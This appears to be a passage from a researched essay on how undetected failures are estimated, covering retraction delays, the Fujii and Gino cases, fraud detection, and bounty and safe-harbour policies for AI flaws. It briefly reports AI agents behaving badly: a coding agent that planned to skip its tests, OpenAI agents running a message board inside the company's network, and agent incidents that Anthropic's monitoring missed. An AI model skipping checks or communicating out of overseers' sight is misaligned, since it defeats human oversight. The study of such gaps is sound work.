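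An outside researcher could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. If the names caused the whole gap, the filter would treat at least 2% of the pairs differently. By the 3/p rule, about 150 pairs would then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. This is far fewer than 3,800, because the applications in each pair have no other differences. But the test would find nothing if the filter penalised something else that differs between the groups, such as postcode or career breaks, because it would be the same in both applications. The researcher would also need a way to submit 300 invented applications.

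### Failures that outsiders can be expected to miss

Outsiders will usually miss small differences in how a system treats groups of people when each decision looks reasonable, including in AI that scores loan applications or sets insurance prices. A small decline in quality for everyone, like Claude Code's 3% drop on one evaluation, is also hard to see.

Outsiders will also miss failures inside a system if nothing unusual reaches them, as with the coding agent that planned to skip its tests or the message board inside OpenAI's network. Auditors with logs could find such failures, unless the written reasoning leaves out what the agent was really doing.

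Omissions are harder to predict. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug without mentioning that it is dangerous with another one the patient takes, the answer may read well. A doctor would probably notice, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have a doctor to hand. If an advertising system never shows a vacancy to older people, they get no rejection to complain about. An outside researcher could find either failure, but only by thinking to test for it.

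Logs alone don't solve this problem. The developer of the hiring filter might have logs of all 7,600 decisions and still never learn about the gap, because none of its customers recorded the applicants' groups or because nobody at the company thought to compare them.

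## How long failures stay hidden and how many are never found

A gap like the one in the hiring filter could last for years before anyone compared the right records, and the company might retire the filter without ever learning of the gap. Nobody can directly time or count such failures, but known errors in science have dates. The time from publication to retraction is the time taken to find the error plus the time taken to correct the record.

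### From publication to retraction

*Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) examined 381 retracted papers and found a median time from publication to retraction of 18 months, but 31% of the papers took more than three years and 18% more than five. Journals don't seem to be getting faster, since the drop in the median from 21 months in 2000–2009 to 17 months in 2020–2023 could be due to chance.

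Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, calculated a longer average time to retraction, 33 months, for 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Much of the difference arises because they used the mean, which a few papers retracted after ten or twenty years can raise substantially while barely changing the median. In their data too, about half of the retractions came within 20 months.

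Both studies found longer delays for misconduct than for error. *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* (Christopher, 2022) found the same using 242 papers.

| Retracted papers | Error | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 381 in rheumatology (medians) | 13 months | 18 months |
| 2,047 in PubMed up to 2012 (means) | 26 months | 47 months |
| 242 in veterinary medicine (medians) | 9 months | 30 months |

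The gap may be smaller in rheumatology because the misconduct figure there includes plagiarism and faked peer review, which journals tend to settle faster. Authors can report their own honest mistakes, but they will usually deny having invented data.

Part of the gap also comes from repeat offenders. In the PubMed data, papers by authors with more than five retractions took 52 months on average to be retracted, compared with 28 months for everyone else's. Once a university concludes that someone has invented data, journals review that person's earlier work and retract old papers along with new ones. The exposure of one research group, the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates, led journals to retract 69 papers in 2011, on average 80 months after publication.

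The delay before retraction also varies by publisher. Oppenlaender calculated a median of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that publishes mostly conference papers, and 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes journals. The difference probably reflects how publishers handle cases at least as much as how quickly readers notice problems. This is hard to check because most of IEEE's notices give little or no reason for the retraction.

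The total delay from publication to retraction can't by itself show how long a problem went unnoticed. Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017), in *Concern noted*, studied expressions of concern, the warnings journals publish about papers, which can be used to roughly split that delay. For 260 papers, the median time from publication to the warning was 900 days. Journals later retracted about a quarter of these papers, typically 263 days after the warning.

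But the 900 days include some of the time spent on correction. An editor publishes a warning only after someone has raised a problem, and may first spend months or years corresponding with the author and the university. Detection therefore takes less than 900 days, and correction takes more than 263.

### Twelve years after the first doubts

Most of the delay in exposing the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii came after other scientists had publicly questioned his data. Fujii published on drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In April 2000 the journal Anesthesia & Analgesia printed a letter from Peter Kranke and two colleagues that criticised his data as "incredibly nice", according to Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*.

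The researchers who wrote the letter had examined 47 of Fujii's papers, published between 1994 and 1999 in five journals. Miller (2012), in *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii*, reports that in 13 of these papers the rate of headaches was identical in every group of patients. Rates in real groups usually differ a little by chance. One exact match would not be suspicious, but 13 were hard to explain. Miller edited one of the five journals, the Canadian Journal of Anesthesia, and later expressed regret that none of them had followed up the letter.

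The follow-up began in 2011, when Fujii sent Miller's journal a manuscript about a drug's effect on the breathing muscles of dogs. Miller thought some of the data were implausible and alerted a professor at Toho University, where Fujii worked. The university found that no ethics committee had approved the experiment and that nobody could prove the data were genuine. It dismissed Fujii in February 2012.

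The trials John Carlisle tested that spring were also Fujii's. In June the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that Fujii had fabricated 172 of the 212 papers it examined (Yentis, 2012, *Infamous names in anaesthesia*). Miller's journal retracted 17 of Fujii's papers in September.

Those 17 papers dated from 1993 to 1997. The newest was about three years old when Kranke's letter appeared, and the oldest about seven. All of them then stood for another twelve years before they were retracted, so correction took up roughly two thirds to four fifths of the total delay. More evidence might have persuaded the journals sooner, but much of it was already in print. Carlisle worked from numbers that Fujii had published, so someone could have run a similar analysis on the earlier papers in 2000.

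The delay also let the fraud grow. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) dates the faked papers from 1993 to 2011, so Fujii kept inventing data for about eleven years after the letter. His later papers make delays look shorter in the statistics than they should. If a journal retracted a 2010 paper in 2012, the database records a delay of two years, close to the average, though readers had had reason to doubt Fujii for a decade.

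The OpenAI agents' message board followed a similar course over weeks instead of years, and most of the delay came after staff had noticed it.

### Why the known delays are too short

Every average of this kind leaves out the failures that nobody has found yet, and those tend to have the longest delays. Suppose 1,000 failures begin on the same day, and that each one still hidden has the same chance of coming to light every month, about 2.7%. Half of them will then surface within 25 months, so the true median delay is 25 months. The share found after t months is:

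share found = 1 − 2^(−t/25)

When an investigator looks after 24 months, 486 of the 1,000 failures have been found. Half of those were found in the first 10 months, so the median delay among known cases is 10 months. The investigator might conclude that the typical failure is found in less than a year, although 514 of the 1,000 are still hidden.

Waiting longer improves the estimate. The median time to discovery among known cases would be 19 months after five years and about 24 months after ten. But this works only if people eventually find all the failures. If they ever find only 40% of them, the typical failure is never found, yet the median among known cases can still be 18 months.

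This problem can create a false trend. In the PubMed data, the average time to retraction fell from 50 months for papers published up to 2002 to 24 months for later papers. But Steen and colleagues collected their data in May 2012, so a paper from 2010 could have a delay of at most 28 months. When they sorted the same papers by year of retraction, the average rose from 30 months for retractions up to 2002 to 34 months for later ones. That comparison is also biased, because a growing literature contains more young papers to retract.

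They estimated how many papers published in 2010 would eventually be retracted. Journals had already retracted 151, and past experience suggested that 68.41% of eventual retractions happen within three years, which gave a total of 151 / 0.6841, or about 221. This is probably too low, because the papers were only 17 to 28 months old at the time of the search. Only about half of eventual retractions happen within 20 months, which would put the total closer to 300. Neither figure includes flawed papers that journals will never retract.

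The same bias affects AI more strongly, because many of the systems are new. A list of agent intrusions compiled in December 2026 can't include one from July that takes six months to notice. Anthropic's January incident took at least that long to notice, so a list compiled in the spring would have missed it. Nobody can yet have observed a three-year delay in finding a failure in a chatbot released in 2025. The short delays in known AI cases are therefore weak evidence that people find AI failures quickly.

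Waiting may uncover fewer failures in AI than in science. A flawed paper stays in print until somebody checks it, but a developer may replace a model before anyone notices what was wrong with it. After that, the only evidence is in whatever logs the company has kept.

### Checking every paper in a sample

The most direct way to estimate what share of failures goes undetected is to examine everything in a sample, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) did this in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. They searched 40 journals for papers published between 1995 and 2014 that mentioned western blots, and checked the images in 20,621 papers by eye. In 782 of the papers (3.8%), the same image, or part of one, was used to represent different experiments.

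At the time, PubMed listed 4,160 retracted papers among more than 24 million, or 0.017%. Papers with duplicated images were over 200 times as common as retracted papers of any kind. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of the 24 million papers have no images, and a duplicated image often calls for a correction instead of a retraction. In 230 of the 782 papers with duplicated images, the duplication was simple enough to be an honest mistake, such as inserting the same picture twice. In another 196, somebody appeared to have altered the image, for example by copying bands within it. These 196 papers make up about 1% of the sample, which is still more than 50 times the retraction rate.

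The survey must also have missed some problems. Bik and her co-authors looked for duplicated images within each paper, so they would not have noticed an image that also appeared in someone else's. They also didn't look for faults in the numbers.

A paper can stay unretracted after people notice its problems, as Fujii's papers did. Comparing an audit with everything others had flagged in the same papers therefore gives a better estimate of how many problems go unnoticed than counting unretracted papers. Aquarius and colleagues made this comparison for the 608 animal studies of brain injury they audited. They judged 243 of the papers problematic, and only 12 of those had come to light some other way, such as through an earlier correction or another reader's comment on PubPeer. The other 231, about 95%, would have had no public warning without the audit.

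That figure comes from a field with an unusually high rate of problems, so it may not apply elsewhere. It could also be too low, since the software kept finding more problems as its image library grew from 50 to 75 million images. Carlisle found far more false data in patient spreadsheets than in manuscripts, which also suggests an undercount.

An equivalent audit in AI would have experts judge a random sample of real conversations, then check how many of the bad answers had already prompted a complaint. Only the developer, or an auditor with access to its logs, could do this. OpenAI has collected some of the necessary data by measuring how often its models respond badly in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

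The gap between the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues and the few entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't show what share of failures went undetected. OpenAI's tests had found the behaviour, and some users surely recognised a harmful answer without telling anyone. Even a full audit of conversations would miss the hiring filter's fault, because no single decision looks wrong.

### What a scandal uncovers

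When an outside event makes people search one group much harder than another, the difference in what they find shows how much normal scrutiny misses. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. In late 2001 one of its clients, the energy company Enron, was found to have misreported its finances. Andersen's other clients then all needed a new auditor, and journalists and investors were looking for more cases like Enron.

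The three economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny couldn't have deterred them. The share of frauds that people detect in normal times is then:

share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

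For example, suppose 9% of companies in each group are misreporting. If the extra scrutiny exposes every case among Andersen's former clients, it catches 9% of them. If normal scrutiny catches only 3% of the other companies, it finds a third of those misreporting.

The real share of frauds detected was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This estimate combines frauds that auditors exposed with accounts that companies had to restate for reasons other than clerical mistakes. Two broader measures gave detected shares of 47% and 52%, which Dyck and his co-authors think are too high because new auditors had no special reason to discover something like price fixing. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by a third gives their estimate of the true figure, about 10%.

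The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and his co-authors compared the groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the scandal exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and didn't just expose them sooner.

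The other assumption is that the scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed every fraud. It probably didn't, so the true share of frauds detected under normal scrutiny is probably lower. If the new auditors and journalists found only 80% of the frauds, that share would be about 27% instead of 33%.

"Fraud" is a loose word here, since companies settled these cases out of court and nobody proved intent. Auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the sample, so the 168 restatements have more influence on the result.

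OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 similarly prompted Anthropic to search its old logs, where it eventually found four incidents that its normal monitoring had missed. If that monitoring usually caught half of such incidents, the chance of missing all four would be about 6%, so it was probably catching fewer than half. But that calculation treats the four as independent, and they weren't, because the company had wrongly believed its tests were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, so even people who know what they are looking for may not find everything.

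OpenAI's disclosure alerted the whole industry at once, so there is no group under normal scrutiny to compare with. A closer match to Andersen would be a scandal at one hiring-software supplier that led its customers to recheck old decisions while its rivals' customers carried on as before. Anyone estimating the undetected share would need to know which employers used which supplier and when each fault began.

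### Comparing two independent searches

When two groups search for flaws separately, the number they both find indicates how many remain. Suppose users report 40 flaws in an AI system and auditors find 30, of which 6 are the same. The auditors found 6 of the users' 40, or 15%. If they found 15% of all the flaws too, then their 30 flaws are 15% of the total:

total flaws = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together the two groups know of 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 flaws, so 136, or 68% of the total, are still unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

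The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the groups had happened to share 4 flaws, the estimate would be 300, and if they had shared 9, it would be about 133.

A larger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 100 conspicuous flaws and 900 obscure ones, and neither users nor auditors ever find an obscure one. Users find 40 of the conspicuous flaws and auditors find 30, including 12 that users also found. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, a tenth of the true total. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, every system missed the same seven planted errors, all of them deletions, so comparing the systems with one another would probably not have revealed them. The estimate is also too low if the auditors begin by reading users' complaints, because they will then confirm flaws they might not have found themselves.

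Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Users may mostly report bad answers while auditors look for unequal treatment in the logs, so the two lists hardly overlap even if each is nearly complete for its own kind of flaw. The developer may fix some of the flaws that users reported before the auditors start. The analyst may also miss matches because people describe the same flaw differently. Missing three of the six matches doubles the estimate to 400.

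The overlap method doesn't suit the two large incident databases because both rely on news reports. For suicide and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had only six individual entries from the AI Incident Database and three cases from the OECD's monitor. If all three of the monitor's cases were among the six, the method would estimate a total of six. If only one was, it would estimate 18. Either total would cover only the cases journalists were likely to report, because a death that no family member connected with a chatbot had almost no chance of entering either database.

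A developer could better estimate how many failures are never found by comparing users' complaints with a random sample of its own conversations. Random sampling doesn't favour conspicuous failures, as complaints may. The sample would still need to be large enough to include some rare failures, and reviewers would need to be able to recognise them.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

A rising count of AI incidents can reflect more use or more reporting as well as more harm, and retraction counts have a similar weakness. An audit of papers can help because the same people apply the same test to old and new ones. Bik and colleagues found image duplications in less than 2% of papers from 1995 to 2002, 3.6% of those from 2003, and around 4% or more in later years. That rise can't come from journals becoming more willing to retract. Some of it may come from image quality, because older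 figures often had lower resolution, which could hide manipulation.

For AI, Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the amount of harm from exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. They first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They apply this approach to Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
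|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Database entries rose sixfold. According to the estimates, total harm rose by only about two thirds, and the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The rest of the increase in entries comes from recording, which rose from 0.83 to 3 entries per million bad responses, a factor of 3.6. Multiplying the changes in the number of conversations, the risk in each conversation and the recording rate (3 × 0.56 × 3.6) gives the sixfold rise. The recording factor is very uncertain because it starts from only two entries, and half of the 2025 entries are safety tests or general accounts.

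Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but the risk per exposure is falling. They call a problem "escalating" when both are rising, "concentrating" when fewer people face a growing risk, and "receding" when neither is getting worse. The labels describe the direction of each change but not its size, so a "mitigating" problem can still harm more people every year, as this one did.

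They also calculated how confident they could be, allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They found a 59% chance that the pattern is mitigating, a 10% chance that it is escalating, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure by applying a single measurement, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, to every chatbot and every month of both years. The threefold rise in estimated exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of chatbot users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, actual exposure rose faster than the estimate.

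The estimated fall in risk also depends on OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Comparing the two years cancels out errors that stay the same in both, such as tests that are always too hard, but not errors that change. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60%, so its figures represent chatbot users as a whole less well in 2025 than in 2024. The other chatbots include Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and designed to agree with its users.

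The method works poorly for deliberate misuse, where the people creating the exposure hide it. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by counting everyone who might be a target, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters called.

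## What volunteers and bounty hunters gain and risk

How many failures stay hidden depends partly on how many people look for them. Someone deciding whether to look faces a rough sum:

expected gain = p × R − T − q × L − C

R is the reward, which can include money, credit and satisfaction, and p is the chance that the finder is right and somebody acts on the report. T is the value of the time spent, q is the chance of a lawsuit, L is the cost of fighting it, and C is the expected damage to the finder's career.

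In an invented example, a scientist suspects that a paper in a neighbouring field is wrong. Checking it would take her 40 hours, which she values at $50 each. She has a 25% chance of being right and getting the journal to act, and would value the credit and satisfaction at $500. She also faces a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $600,000 to defend. The paper's author has no influence over her career, so C is zero. Her expected gain is $125 − $2,000 − $3,000, a loss of $4,875.

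Suppose a correction would save other laboratories $200,000 in wasted experiments. Their expected benefit from her check is $50,000, ten times what it costs her, but she receives none of it. If she considers only her own gain, she won't check the paper. Said (2025) argues more generally in *Bounty Hunters for Science* that ordinary science exposes too little faked research, because the work is difficult and awkward and few people want to do it.

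She would break even if the total reward for a successful report were $20,000. With protection from lawsuits, she would need only $8,000, so in this example legal protection is worth as much to her as another $12,000 in reward.

### Unpaid work and credit

Even well-known sleuths may have no steady funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing* (2023). Emilia Şercan, a Romanian journalist and academic, has exposed plagiarism in the doctorates of two prime ministers and several other ministers with no funding beyond small payments for her articles. Elisabeth Bik accepts donations through the website Patreon.

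These people either value the work itself or can do it quickly. Someone who has compared thousands of western blots may need minutes for a check that would take a beginner days, so T falls with practice. This may be one reason about ten commenters account for so much of the early criticism on PubPeer.

Publishers have started to offer finders credit. Retraction Watch's *Noticed* (2025) reports that Frontiers, which publishes more than 200 journals, began asking finders in 2024 whether they wanted to be thanked in retraction notices. A notice published in March 2025 thanked Alexander Magazinov, a mathematician and software engineer. Clare Francis, a pseudonym that one or more sleuths have used since the early 2010s, chose to appear as "the concerned reader". Pesquisa FAPESP's *Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, wanted his journal to name finders too, but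 said that researchers with retracted papers, and their institutions, generally oppose it.

Credit is worth most to a scientist who can put it on a CV, but a named finder is easier to sue. Anonymity removes most of the legal and career risk, along with the credit. About ten years ago, the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued to learn who had criticised his images on PubPeer. One judge sided with him, but a Michigan court ruled on appeal that US law protected the anonymous reports.

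A journal can also name a finder without consent. BMC Nephrology published a correction that included an email from the paper's authors naming the sleuth, who had not agreed to be named. According to Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026), the publisher called the naming an administrative error, and the journal removed the email after Retraction Watch asked about it.

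### The cost of winning a lawsuit

Data Colada is a blog by three professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In 2021 they alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a behavioural scientist at its business school. Harvard investigated and placed Gino on leave, and the three then summarised the evidence in four posts. In August 2023 Gino, who denies the allegations, sued them and Harvard for defamation.

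The bloggers were told that their legal defence could cost $600,000. A crowdfunding campaign passed its $250,000 target in less than two days. On 11 September 2024 a federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed all of Gino's claims against them (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He ruled that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered their criticisms, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *The seemingly endless story part 2* (2024).

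The bloggers won, but they faced a legal threat for 13 months. They had tenure, public profiles and many supporters. A doctoral student without these advantages might reasonably have kept quiet about the same evidence. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, doubted that crowdfunding could sustain more than a handful of people.

The lawsuit helped the bloggers in one way, by making Harvard's 1,288-page investigation report public. The report described an earlier version of the data for a study published in 2020, so the bloggers could compare it with the version Gino had posted. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, concluded that they had correctly worked out how the numbers had changed. Gino still disputes Harvard's finding on that study, and says that forensic experts for both sides disagreed with the timeline of computer files the finding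 relied on.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 Joun also ruled for Harvard on her eight remaining claims, but he stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider one breach-of-contract claim. Harvard's defamation claim, which alleges that she gave it a falsified dataset, is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

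Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, has suggested defamation insurance or a legal fund like the one for climate scientists. In the example above, 200 finders with the same risk could each pay $3,000 to cover the one $600,000 lawsuit expected among them. Insurance would spare them financial ruin, but each would still bear the $3,000 cost unless a research funder or publisher paid it.

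### A share of the settlement

Sholto David's case brought a much larger reward. David is a molecular biologist who reportedly works for a biotech firm in Wales and has commented on thousands of papers, according to WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025). In January 2024 he published a blog post about apparent image duplication and manipulation in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He found the papers by following chains of co-authors from an earlier case.

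That April he sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of the money recovered. Dana-Farber settled in December 2025 for $15 million, and David receives $2,625,000 of that, or 17.5%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*. The institute admitted that its researchers had misrepresented images and data in 14 articles, for example by rotating or stretching an image and reusing it for a different experiment.

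At that size, even a 1 in 500 chance of success would cover the scientist's $5,000 costs in the invented example. But David had posted his findings about three months before he sued, and had never brought such a case before, so the prospect of money probably didn't prompt his original search, though it may have paid for the lawsuit. According to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), his lawyer, Eugenie Reich, said most of the evidence had been in plain sight for a long time, and that David had combined it in a form the government could act on.

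Anyone hoping to copy David would need a case that involves US government money, and would usually wait longer than his 20 months, because such cases typically take at least three years. The award depends on the grant money, not the scientific damage, so exposing problems in an influential paper that had no federal grant would earn nothing. Recent court challenges to the reward provision add uncertainty.

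Insiders can earn more but also have more to lose. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory technician, received $33.8 million of Duke University's $112.5 million settlement. Said proposes extending such rewards to research fraud in general, with larger payments for students who report their supervisors, because those students may lose a dissertation or job reference. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects. Said suggests adding at least $1 million a year to the Office of Research Integrity's budget of about $15 million.

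The risk to a career can outweigh such a reward. A student with a 25% chance of success and a 50% chance of losing a career they value at $1 million would need a $2 million reward to break even. A $10,000 bounty would hardly matter to that student, but it might persuade an outsider who risks only a few evenings.

### Betting against a drug company

Some finders have profited by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. A short seller who finds faked research behind a company's drug can profit if the share price falls when others learn of it.

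The biotech company Cassava Sciences was developing simufilam, an Alzheimer's drug based partly on research by Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York. In 2021 a lawyer for two scientists, Geoffrey Pitt and David Bredt, petitioned the US drug regulator, the FDA, to stop Cassava's trials. Matthew Schrag, the Vanderbilt neurologist who later examined Sylvain Lesné's paper, was asked to help and found signs of image tampering. PharmaVoice reports that Pitt and Bredt later admitted shorting Cassava's shares. The FDA denied the petition.

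Cassava's shares rose more than 20-fold to above $146 between January and July 2021, and by March 2025 they traded below $2, according to Stempel (2025). Someone who sold borrowed shares at the peak and bought them back at $2 would have made about $144 a share. Someone who sold borrowed shares in January 2021, at about $7, would have faced a loss of almost $140 a share by July, even if they were right about the science, and could have run out of money before the price fell.

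They also risk a lawsuit. Cassava sued four other short sellers for defamation in 2022, but dropped the case after prosecutors charged Wang with fraud in 2024, as Cohen reported. Wang pleaded not guilty. In a separate settlement with the SEC, Cassava agreed to pay $40 million and Wang $50,000, without admitting or denying the allegations. The company abandoned simufilam for Alzheimer's after disappointing trial results. In March 2025 a judge let several of its critics pursue a claim that Cassava had sued them maliciously to suppress criticism.

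The market rewards only findings that move a share price, so it gives no one a reason to check a paper on, say, sleep in adolescents, even if many doctors rely on it.

### Paying people to check papers

The ERROR project tries to pay for ordinary checking by copying the bug bounties that software companies offer for reporting flaws. Reviewers search highly cited papers, including their data and code, and earn more for more serious errors. Authors receive a small fee for taking part and more if their work proves reliable, according to *ERЯOR* by Elson, Hussey and colleagues. The project's founders also want to estimate whether finding errors saves more than the search costs.

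The project's first completed review, in May 2024, examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked 10% of the studies Wessel surveyed and found minor errors, such as miscopied values, that didn't affect the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study. He said in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that they found more mistakes and introduced some of their own.

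Wessel suggested that $1,000 might persuade a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year to look for a mistake in a paper. At that salary, $1,000 pays for about 36 hours of work. Money may also draw in people who otherwise wouldn't bother. Before helping to found ERROR, Ruben Arslan put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his own work and received one submission. He then offered to pay, as he explains in *Bug Bounty Program*.

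ERROR removes most of the legal and career risk because authors must agree to the review. But someone who has invented data is unlikely to agree, so the project should be much better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. The error rates it finds may also be lower than those in the wider literature, because careful authors have less to fear from volunteering. Wessel chose a paper he had written alone so that no former student would suffer if the reviewer found something serious.

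### Do rewards encourage false accusations?

People who profit from finding faults have a reason to exaggerate them or make them up. Cassava used this argument against its critics. According to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava implies 'short-sellers' to blame for leaking CUNY report alleging scientific misconduct*, when Science published a leaked university report on Wang's research, the company complained that the article quoted someone paid by a lawyer for short sellers, but the company said little about the report's main findings.

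The usual reply is that other people can check the evidence, whatever the finder's motive. Bik also examined the Cassava allegations and described image problems. She wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *Cassava Sciences* (2021) that nobody had paid her for the analysis, that she was not accusing anyone of misconduct, and that original images might resolve some of her concerns. Said adds that scientists already respond to incentives that don't always favour the truth, so unpaid critics can be biased too.

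This reply is stronger for some rewards than for others. Under the False Claims Act, David received money only after Dana-Farber had settled with the government. A short seller can profit as soon as other investors believe an accusation, even if it later proves false. Requiring short sellers to disclose their positions when they accuse a company would at least give readers a reason to check the claim carefully.

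Even when a bounty is paid only for verified reports, someone has to do the verifying. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and an AI tool can write a plausible report for $1, with a 2% chance that it is right. The sender gains an average of $19 per report and so has a reason to send thousands, while the recipient has to read an average of 50 to find one real error. A $25 deposit, which the sender loses if the report is wrong, would turn that gain into an average loss of $5.50. But it might also deter an honest finder who is short of money or doesn't trust whoever judges the reports.

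### What AI developers pay for

AI companies have long experience with bounties for security holes, which usually have a clear victim and a clear fix. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, including changes up to August 2025. About 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% had a policy for accepting unpaid reports, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw.

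Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Others may accept them under general rules. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fixed an AI flaw of a kind its policy didn't mention. But finders can't know in advance whether a company will accept such a flaw, which lowers p.

The table counts the policies that expressly accept or exclude some common kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
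|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

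The companies mostly pay for flaws that threaten their systems, customers' data or intellectual property. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AI Incident Database entries that involved companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database overrepresents newsworthy harms, so the actual gap may be smaller.

Companies have practical reasons for these exclusions. OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not separate faults it can fix directly, and Google argued that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. A company that paid for every invented fact could spend a lot on reports of a problem it already knows about. That is a reason not to pay for individual examples, but a much weaker reason to ignore a pattern, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice about one drug in most conversations.

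Google runs a separate reward programme for abuse risks, and Anthropic has extended its bounties to jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards. OpenAI and seven other companies accepted reports of AI problems through a different channel but did not pay for them.

Where bounties for AI flaws exist, the pay is similar to that for ordinary security flaws. Piao and colleagues found public reward terms for AI flaws at only 33 companies, about one in eight. Twenty used the same scale for both kinds of flaw, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

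### Bans and safe harbours

Reading a published paper doesn't require its author's permission, but testing a chatbot usually requires an account that its developer can close. A researcher trying to make a model give dangerous advice may look just like someone who wants the advice. If the researcher's other projects rely on the same model, losing access could hurt them more than any bounty would help.

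Written policies can make researchers less sure which tests are allowed. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote strictly prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious lawyer could read as covering many useful tests. Policies that mention legal requirements often tell researchers only to obey all applicable laws, so researchers have to work out which laws a test might break.

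A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Some form of it appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. That is roughly 54 of the 264 companies, or a fifth. The count relied largely on the headings in each policy, so it may have missed promises placed elsewhere. The share may well have risen since, as more than 15 companies updated their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025, seven of them to mention AI flaws for the first time.

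A safe harbour may not protect testers who study problems that the company's policy excludes. If a company promises protection only for research within its rules and puts hallucinations out of scope, someone testing whether its model invents medical advice can expect no reward and has no clear promise of protection.

### Failures that fall outside the rules

Judging by these policies, almost nobody offers outsiders money to find ordinary factual errors. Five companies also excluded flaws that a finder couldn't reproduce reliably, which would rule out a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000 conversations. No category in the table clearly covers a gradual loss of quality like Claude Code's, or a chatbot leaving out important information.

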